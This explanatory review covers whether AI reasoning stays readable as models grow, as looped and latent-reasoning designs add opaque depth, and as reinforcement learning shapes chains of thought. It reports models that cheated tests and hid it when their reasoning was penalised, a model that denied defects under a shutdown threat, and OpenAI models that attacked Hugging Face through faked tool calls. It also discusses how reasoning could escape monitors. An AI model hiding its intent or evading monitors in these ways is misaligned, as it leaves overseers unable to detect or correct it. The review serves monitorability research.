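Researchers have found simple directions and a few basic attention patterns at every larger model size where they have carefully tested for them, and in several cases these became clearer as size increased. But the models in those tests were much smaller than the largest systems. Armstrong and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and did not try to transfer sparse autoencoder features or circuits, which they say may need a different kind of map. Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in models with trillions of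 parameters, such as Kimi K3, though his detailed percentages come from Qwen3-32B.

Even if larger models have cleaner neurons, they also have many more of them. If nobody understood 3% of the neurons in a network of 10 million, 300,000 would be unexplained, nearly as many as GPT-2 XL has in total. AI agents can now write descriptions at that scale, but they would still have to work out which combinations of neurons matter, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. Cammarata is more hopeful because he thinks each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

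Anthropic's interpretability team, which has some of the best access to frontier models, historically aimed to decompose a model fully into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning. Lindsey attributes the change mainly to urgent need and does not say that decomposition has failed. Still, a complete account of a frontier model does not appear to be close.

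A better test of size would apply the same tools to a family of models ranging from about a billion parameters to the frontier, with effort in proportion to each model's size. The models would need to share a design and training recipe, because larger models have often had more reinforcement learning too, and a change in readability could come from either size or training. The test would include tasks that require planning over many steps, as well as refusal and sentiment. Large developers could run it on their own models, while outsiders would have to rely on open-weight families.

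## What recurrent and latent-reasoning architectures change

Developers can also change how information flows through a network, and this can affect opacity more than size does. Standard transformers have to write out long chains of reasoning as tokens, but several newer designs relax or drop that requirement. Opaque serial depth measures how far a design does so by the longest chain of computation it can perform without producing readable text.

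### Counting the steps

A layer performs a huge number of operations in parallel, but it can't start until the layer below has finished. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in a modern frontier model at around 100. Such a model can therefore take about 100 sequential steps before it writes a token.

The computation for the next token starts again at the bottom layer. It can use results from earlier positions, but attention in layer 60, for example, reads only what the first 59 layers computed there. Every path through the activations goes from lower layers to higher ones, so in a 100-layer model no path crosses more than 100 layers, however long the text is.

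Now suppose the developer runs 50 of those 100 layers four times for each token and the other 50 once. The longest unwritten chain becomes

$$50 + 4 \times 50 = 250$$

If the model instead feeds its final vector straight back into the first layer, and does this for 1,000 steps without writing anything, the chain can reach

$$1{,}000 \times 100 = 100{,}000$$

A standard model that wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning would go through its layers just as many times, but its opaque depth would still be 100.

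### From layers to circuits

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of a network's depth. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) ask whether a normalisation step should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple linear one. To avoid such questions, they use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They rewrite the network as a circuit of simple operations, each taking at most two numbers, and count the operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen at the same time count once. For example, adding $n$ numbers takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ steps, because a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one number remains.

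Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies a nonlinear function (1), for 2 steps. The second multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function again (1), for 4 steps. The output multiplies (1) and adds four numbers (2), for 3 steps. The total depth is 9.

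Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit is there because a giant lookup table could imitate any network without doing its reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the bound on a text of $T$ tokens is

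$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

which comes to 11,662 at the longest text the model accepts. The length of the text hardly matters.

For a language model, researchers then mark some points in the circuit as readable and measure only the stretches between them. The result depends heavily on which points they mark. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two tests for whether a point is readable. One is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what is stored there, and the other is whether training pushed the contents towards human text.

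*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) develops the second test into a rule that people can apply before training begins. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human-readable material, if developers have not added outputs without a human meaning, and if they have not altered the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. The last condition is there because a developer could otherwise translate each vector into a long block of text and translate it back at the next step. The text would look like language but serve the same function as the vector.

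For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vectors and $S$ the length of the text. Take 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes $52 + 17 + 17 = 86$, so the depth is 8,600. Doubling the number of layers would double this, but doubling the length of the vectors would add only 400. Developers can therefore make standard transformers much larger without adding much opaque depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000.

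Some architectural changes even reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. The same software gave 11,268 for a Gemma model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model was an untrained test design with only 28 layers, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

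People may be unable to follow a model's reasoning even when its depth is low. Sheffield and colleagues classify tokens as readable based on where they came from, so tokens still count as readable if reinforcement learning turns the model's text into gibberish. A high depth can also mislead. They regard the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a flaw in their definition, because it comes from a long sequence of very small calculations.

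### Loops, latent steps and memory

A looped transformer adds depth by running the same layers again. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, a token passes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers, though the model stores the weights of only eight. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use for each token.

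Looped models are attractive because they gain depth without more weights to store. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. The advantage looks smaller in fairer comparisons. *SMELT* (2026) held computation per token, parameter count and memory for earlier tokens roughly equal, and estimated a saving of about 7% to 18% in training.

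Looped models still write tokens and can still write a chain of thought. Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta, replaces the written steps with vectors. Where an ordinary model would choose a token, Coconut passes its final vector directly to the first layer as the next "thought". Choosing a token normally stops the training signal from flowing back to the previous step. In Coconut, the signal flows back through the vectors, so training adjusts them to be useful to the next step, whether or not they correspond to anything a person could put into words.

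Models can also carry unwritten computation from one token to the next while producing ordinary text. In the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design, each step receives both the last token and the vector from which the model chose it. A reader would see normal sentences, but the chain of computation could continue through the vectors from the first token to the last. Geiping and colleagues describe a variant of their looped model with a similar property. A transformer stores results from earlier tokens for its attention steps to read, normally with separate storage for each layer. If all the loops share storage, an early loop on a new token can read the result of a late loop on the previous one. Even with only ten loops per token, the unwritten chain can then grow longer with each token.

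Vector memory works the same way over longer periods. Suppose a 100-layer system reads a stored vector at the start of each session, passes it through its layers once and writes the result back. After 500 sessions, the stored vector could result from 50,000 layers of processing that nobody has read. If the system kept its notes in text instead, each session would start from something readable.

Models whose weights keep changing are harder to classify. Sheffield and colleagues don't count ordinary further training between sessions as added depth, because they treat it as something the company does to the model and not as part of the model's reasoning. But some systems update their own weights many times while working on one answer. The updated weights then store unreadable intermediate results, and each update can lengthen the chain. They worry most about versions in which an outer round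 of training teaches the model to make its updates useful, since that directly rewards the model for leaving itself information in this form. They accept that a reasonable definition could exempt the simpler versions.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared several of these designs mathematically. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{cot}$ the number of unwritten reasoning steps. $O(\cdot)$ means the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor.

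| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Recurrent network | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $O(L\,T_{cot}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Vector memory that persists between uses | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

Recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from each token to the next, add only one short step of computation per token. Latent reasoning adds a full pass through the network at each reasoning step. A looped transformer that repeats all its layers $k$ times is $k$ times as deep as a single pass through them, so it may be slightly or far deeper than current models.

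### The dispute over Astra

Looped transformers were mostly a subject of academic research until 1 September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

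In July, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which helps explain the alarm. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". That limit ruled out the worst interpretation, that Astra did most of its thinking in loops. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable for reasons unrelated to architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the day after the report, guesses that the model uses three or four loops. It also agrees that 32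 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

Pachocki's figure is less precise than it sounds because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues, who include Greenblatt, point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors without contradicting Pachocki's statement. They think greater depth may have contributed to the fall in Astra's monitorability. OpenAI initially denied that architecture caused the fall, but Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study lists architectural choices among the causes.

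A company could have a claim about its model's depth checked without publishing the model's design. Redwood Research suggests that outside evaluators interview employees, who would also have a way to tell the evaluators about false statements. The company would give its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated by the same method.

Many critics were more worried about what would come next. Greenblatt noted that a looped model might have a "dial" for the number of loops, which OpenAI had set low but could easily turn up. Adding depth to an ordinary transformer makes all of its training slower and more expensive, but a developer can train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more, as Geiping and colleagues did when they ran Huginn with 64. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, added that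 other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Published models give some reason to doubt that they will. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, but Ouro, also from 2025, used four. Loopie, a 2026 model with 20 billion parameters, used two, and the models in *SMELT*, with up to 54 billion parameters, ran half of their layers twice. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and its developers found that a third pass improved it too little to justify the computation. Small models have also become unstable in training as the number of loops rises. But none of these models is close to Astra in size, and the September analysis relied on an AI model's summaries for most of this literature, which its author did not read. A new training method could also make more loops worthwhile.

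### How much depth is too much?

It would be useful to know the depth at which written reasoning stops being informative. AI safety researcher Fabien Roger would say that a model no longer relies mainly on text once information can pass through more than 100,000 serial operations without being put into words. By his count, GPT-3 performs about 400 serial operations per token, so it could run about 250 loops before exceeding that threshold.

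That count must treat a whole matrix multiplication as roughly one operation, since GPT-3 has 96 layers. The formula from Sheffield and colleagues, applied to GPT-3's published dimensions, gives the same pass a depth of about 8,000, and the model would cross the threshold after about 12 loops. A threshold of this kind therefore means little without an agreed way to measure depth.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such limits are far too loose in any case. He has asked experts in circuit complexity how much safety comes from limiting a circuit's depth, and so far they agree that the limit has to be very low. In his view, a company that lets a model run for hundreds of steps between tokens can't claim to be safe on the grounds that the model still writes English. Complexity theory offers some support for a strict limit. Under widely believed conjectures, very shallow circuits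 can't solve some problems that computers can solve efficiently, including certain kinds of planning. But these results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't establish how much planning a circuit of depth 10,000 can do.

The September analysis cites two rough estimates from experiments. In one, a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it could do without writing out its reasoning, measured by how long a person would take. In the other, a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a harmful side task while doing an ordinary one. If both relationships were smooth power laws, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long without written reasoning but improve its evasion by only about 30%. Both figures are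 uncertain, and extra loops would probably add less than extra layers because they reuse the same weights.

The amount of hidden reasoning a model needs also depends on the trick it is trying. In the Hugging Face incident, the models faked tool calls, which are requests to run a program. The September analysis guesses that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could not devise a robust version of this scheme without writing it down, but that one with 10 or 20 times the depth might. The model could then hide further reasoning in the fake calls, so it would not have to do all its planning internally. OpenAI was not monitoring those runs at the time, so the incident does not show that the trick would get past a monitor.

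As developers add loops, models thus need written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks, starting with those they can nearly do without it. A model that could take 1,000 latent steps would need written reasoning for hardly any task, so results from standard transformers would provide very little evidence about it.

### Whether tools for reading activations carry over

Anyone who has the weights of a recurrent or latent-reasoning model can still record its activations at every loop or latent step, so the question is whether existing tools can interpret them.

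In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose found that most of the techniques they took from transformer research also worked on recurrent language models such as Mamba. They tried steering the models by adding vectors to their activations, reading their developing predictions at each layer, and probing for knowledge in models trained to give false answers under certain conditions. However, Mamba is not a demanding test of deep hidden reasoning. It passes a hidden state from token to token, but its update rule is simple enough that a circuit can compute the same result mostly in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore assign it only moderately greater depth than a comparable transformer.

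Looped models may be easier to read than ordinary networks of the same depth. If developers train a looped model to stop after any number of loops, its final layers must be able to turn the state after each loop into a sensible token, so researchers can use those layers to decode every intermediate state. In an informal test on a version of Ouro with 2.6 billion parameters, the predicted token was the same after every loop in more than 95% of cases. A monitor could concentrate on the remaining cases, where the extra loops changed the prediction. Many of those changes only affected phrasing, though. A single decoded token also reveals much less than a paragraph of reasoning, and it doesn't show why the prediction changed.

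High probe accuracy can be misleading in looped models. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, used reinforcement learning to train a tiny looped model, with 2.3 million parameters, on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop then scored a perfect 1.0 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. But probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input before any layer had processed it. A single bit recording whether the leak was present scored 0.99. The probes may have detected only the leak, so their success was no evidence that they could follow the model's reasoning through the loops. Researchers who probe larger looped models will need the same controls.

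How opaque a design is judged to be can depend on whether tools can read its activations. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and improves the draft over repeated passes, carrying vectors as well as text from one pass to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* gives its opaque depth as 28.6 times that of the corresponding standard Gemma model if people can't read what is carried between passes, but only 1.1 times if they can. The researchers argue that interpretability methods can often reveal what these vectors encode. Sheffield and colleagues still class the design as deep, because nothing in its training tied the vectors to human language. They value interpretability work but doubt that it can fully replace a readable chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow.

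Both positions are reasonable because the first concerns what researchers can read in one model today, while the second concerns what they can count on before they have trained the next one and can probe it.

A change of architecture mostly means more work for white-box methods. Researchers would have to retrain probes, check whether a direction found at one loop means the same thing at another, and rebuild circuit tracing to follow a computation through repeated passes. They would also have far more to read, since 1,000 latent steps produce 1,000 sets of activations and no text to suggest where to look. The results from Mamba and small looped models give some reason to think that simple concepts will remain detectable. They don't show that anyone could reconstruct a long plan from those activations, as readers sometimes can from a written chain of thought.

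## What reinforcement learning and other changes in training do

Two models with the same architecture can differ in how readable they are, because training determines what a model writes in its reasoning and how it represents things internally. If the training claim is right, reasoning will become harder to follow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. So far, the amount of reinforcement learning seems to have mattered less than what developers score and what data they use.

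### How scoring an answer changes the reasoning

Given a prompt $x$, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought $z$ and then an output $o$. In the simplest form of RL, the output gets a score $R(o)$, and training moves the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$R(o)\,\nabla_\theta\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)\bigr]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. The second term makes a high-scoring output more likely after the same reasoning. The first makes the reasoning itself more likely, even though nobody scored it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the *Monitoring Monitorability* study, describes this as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

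Training can also reinforce a pointless phrase by chance, making it slightly more likely because the model wrote it in an attempt that happened to succeed. Over many attempts such accidents should mostly cancel out, but OpenAI lists this kind of drift among the ways RL could harm monitorability. It also lists limits on thinking time, which push the model to write less.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring a chain of thought to transfer learning, in which researchers take what a network learned for one task and use it for another. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-scoring output, and a monitor then uses the same text to predict something about that output, such as whether it is safe. A model repairing a program may need to write down which function failed, but it can score just as well without writing that it plans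 to make the tests pass by a trick.

If the developer also scores the reasoning text, the total reward becomes $R(o) + \lambda S(z)$, where $S(z)$ is negative if the reasoning mentions cheating and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As Yudkowsky argued about detectors in general, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it. If cheating raises $R(o)$, the model gets more reward by cheating without mentioning it than by not cheating.

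*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that scoring only the output can have a milder version of this effect. One cause is the spillover from answers to reasoning that Korbak and colleagues warned about. The other is that the output depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning tends to come before safe-looking outputs, and the first term in the formula then strengthens that reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem, and together the remedies gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

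### Heavy training on outcomes

OpenAI's study measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed something about the task and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour had changed. Others used problems with only a few valid solutions and asked the monitor which steps the model had taken. The rest tested whether the monitor could predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheated its tests.

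Average monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's frontier RL runs and then changed little. OpenAI concludes that RL at current scale does not materially degrade monitorability, but says that much larger runs might. The average covers many environments, so it can stay level while monitorability falls in some of them. Monitorability also varied widely between environments. The models were very hard to monitor on Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can see a model reasoning about how to please the user.

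Model size had a clearer effect than RL. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold, gave each the same RL tasks, and compared them at equal capability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. But a larger network does more computation for each token it writes, which could plausibly explain the pattern. If the pattern holds, larger pretraining runs could make written reasoning less informative even if RL does no harm.

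The early rise in monitorability doesn't happen in every RL run. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) looked for it across several model families, using RL in which a program checks the answers. The gain depended strongly on the training data, especially on how diverse they were and whether they included instruction-following tasks. Very hard training tasks produced almost no gain. Letting models reason longer during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance. These results make it less likely that the gain will carry over to more capable models, since developers want models that can work on hard problems for a long time.

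In the same study, models were consistently less monitorable on harder tasks. This counts against Korbak and colleagues' expectation that difficulty forces reasoning into the text, although a model could write more on a hard task and still leave more out. The paper links the overall gain in monitorability to models settling on a narrower range of responses. It also reports that higher monitorability often went with less attention from the answer back to the reasoning. A rising monitorability score is therefore weak evidence that a model is making more use of what it writes.

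Results on chain-of-thought controllability also conflict. A study described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* found that reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, but OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase it.

### Odd wording

Reasoning models already show some signs of drifting into private shorthand. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" as an example of the inscrutable phrases a model can learn to use, and warns that more RL alone could make monitoring unviable. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* says that GPT-5 has produced gibberish in its reasoning, but that overall, models still mostly reason in an understandable way where it matters.

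These examples show that odd wording occurs, but not how often or whether it increases steadily with the amount of RL. In OpenAI's tests, which included GPT-5 Thinking, most frontier reasoning models were still fairly monitorable, so a monitor can evidently work despite some gibberish. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's model of that name still wrote readable reasoning by default in October 2026, after another year of progress.

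Developers can also try to keep a model's reasoning readable. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly put some effort into making the reasoning of its R1 model more readable. One suggestion is to paraphrase a model's reasoning during training before the model continues from it, so that a phrase with a private meaning would stop being useful.

Even perfectly clear text may leave out an essential step. Anwar and colleagues therefore had a language model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They took the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 1 give a score of $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$.

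They used this score to measure the effect of compression, a common way to save money by rewarding correct answers that use fewer words. The average for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of science questions after 200 training steps, and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These losses are modest, but they occurred even though training did not penalize the content of the reasoning.

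### When developers score the reasoning

As OpenAI scaled up RL, its models found more complex ways to cheat that were harder to detect. Their reasoning often revealed the cheating, which made it tempting to penalise that reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that with enough of this training pressure, models learned to hide their intent in the chain of thought, as thezvi explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

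Google has since reported on a small training run of its own in which the reasoning was under this kind of pressure (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run did not contribute to any production model. By the end, words related to hacking (taking shortcuts to a high score) appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions had risen by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

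Taken at face value, these figures imply that for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89. By the end, it took about 126 on the same tasks and mentioned about 80, so the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A careful monitor could still have caught many of the shortcuts, because the model disclosed nearly two-thirds of them, though apparently in fewer words. But anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

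The report compares this with a similar run in which training no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning, rather than RL in general, caused the fall. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their verdicts as a training signal.

### Accidents in released models

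In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of models that people were already using. During some RL runs, the grader, a language model that scores transcripts, could see the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller ones. The company had a policy against grading reasoning and discovered the breach only when it built an automated system to look for it. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

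Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by news of the accidental grading. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the mistake and got the same result. These checks would probably have revealed a large effect.

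A small but dangerous effect might have gone undetected. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of those attempts and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review multiplies the percentages incorrectly and gives a figure ten times higher). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer estimates perhaps a 3% chance that training suppressed mentions of this sort.

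So the question is how much weak pressure it takes to change a rare kind of statement. OpenAI's measurements can't exclude the possibility that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores. If training involved ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the affected text could amount to

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^{9}$$

tokens. Redwood Research thinks this may be more RL than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. OpenAI ran its own experiments on how quickly scoring changes reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. They tested traits such as how confident the reasoning sounds. Whether a model occasionally mentions a bad goal could be more sensitive, or less.

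If the bad case were true, people could probably still see a harmful act in progress in the model's reasoning, because the model would still need to plan it. But they would have lost earlier evidence that the model had a harmful goal. The loss could also spread to new models, since OpenAI sometimes trains them on the outputs of old ones. Redwood Research suspects that this practice, along with the spillover from scoring outputs, may matter more than the accident did.

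Anthropic has accidentally exposed chains of thought to the reward function more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected about 8% of chains of thought during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training.

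These accidents make it harder to use present models as a baseline. If a successor is less monitorable, researchers will want to know whether training put more pressure on its reasoning than on its predecessor's. For several recent models, the developers did not know what pressure the reasoning had been under until after release. Better measurement may help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for estimating which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

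### The same habit, trained in different ways

Training also affects how easily white-box methods can read a model. Researchers often test these methods on model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, because they can check a tool's answer against that flaw. Most flaws are planted with one of a few convenient training recipes. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the recipe affects the result.

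They gave small models three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They trained in each habit with seven methods, which differed in three respects:

- The training material was either example conversations, documents that mention the habit indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
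- In some versions, the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text.
- Most methods added the habit to a finished model. One worked it into the data for the model's original DPO stage, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might really arise.

With two base models of about a billion parameters each and some repeated runs, this produced 61 model organisms. A habit is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it at similar rates. They then tried four tools. Two were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The third took the difference between the altered and original models' activations and added it to the activations as the model wrote, to see how the text changed. The fourth was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations.

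For most habits and tools, success in finding the habit varied widely with the training method, and no method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. Models that learned the habit during the original DPO stage were usually among the hardest. Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the habit clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. Three runs that differed only in data order gave similar results, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the differences, although the researchers repeated only the cake models.

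The largest drop came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models this way. The activation oracle identified the habit in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the models that had learned from them. The figure was 5.6% when the teacher had learned its habit through DPO. One possible explanation is that the usual training data have an unnatural style, which leaves an obvious trace in the activations, and that a student does not acquire this trace when it learns from the teacher's ordinary answers.

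An auditor who had tested the oracle only on the directly trained models would reasonably expect it to find a habit of this strength about 41% of the time. For students of DPO teachers, that estimate would be seven times too high. An auditor who tests only one training recipe cannot tell how much of the success is due to the tool and how much to the way the flaw was introduced. A natural flaw in a future model will come from a training process that no benchmark has reproduced. Developers already train models on the outputs of earlier ones, so the recipe that made the habit hardest to detect here is also one of the more realistic.

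The study tested only tiny models with harmless habits, none of which were learned through RL on checkable answers. Szablewski and colleagues expect that flaws from earlier stages of training would be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this. Other internal features seem less sensitive to the training recipe. Armstrong and colleagues transferred a refusal direction between model families from different developers with little loss, perhaps because all those developers trained their models extensively to refuse, which they would not do for a rare, accidental flaw.

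The strongest results also depended on comparing the altered model with the original, and the tools did worse without the original. Auditors of a frontier model often have no clean version for comparison.

### Training for readable reasoning

Training may be able to make reasoning more informative as well as less. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proposed rewarding a model for reasoning that carries information about its output, and used this reward during RL to stop the reasoning from degrading. Their October paper turns the idea into a separate training stage that can follow others. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor catches.

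For each prompt, the model produces $n$ pairs of reasoning $z_i$ and output $o_i$. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability it gives to output $o_i$ after reasoning $z_k$. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. This compares how likely the output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the reasoning sampled for that prompt. Take two chains of thought, one that plans an honest solution and one that plans a trick. If the honest program has a probability of 0.8 after the honest plan and 0.2 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the logarithm comes to $\log(0.8/0.5) \approx 0.47$. If both chains of thought were vague and the program were equally likely after either, it would be 0.

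A model could game this reward by inventing a code, such as using an innocent word to mean that it was about to cheat. The text would then contain plenty of information that no monitor could use. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how much the model's outputs after a given chain of thought can differ from the original model's. They also focus training on the least informative reasoning, because a few very clear examples could otherwise raise the average.

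They tested the method on three models with damaged reasoning. On the compressed version of GPT-OSS-120B, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which the training did not include, it recovered 24%.

The second model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. Before the repair, 86.3% of its programs cheated and the monitor caught 1.4% of those. Afterwards, 26.6% cheated and the monitor still caught only 37.4% of those. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Most of the improvement came from the model writing honest plans and following them, rather than from admitting to tricks.

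The third was a customer-support model that had read synthetic documents describing a monitor and a threat to shut down models caught concealing defects. Nobody had trained it on examples of hidden reasoning or penalised its chain of thought, yet it denied defects in 55.6% of relevant cases and reasoned less openly about doing so. After the extra training, it denied them in 24.5% of cases, and the monitor's success rate in catching the denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

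The method also helped models with undamaged reasoning. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, a probe of the model's activations predicted whether its answer would be safe with 80.2% accuracy, up from 71.4%, with safe and unsafe answers weighted equally. Two monitors that read the text each improved by about ten points. Training seems able to make some safety-relevant information easier to find in both the text and the activations.

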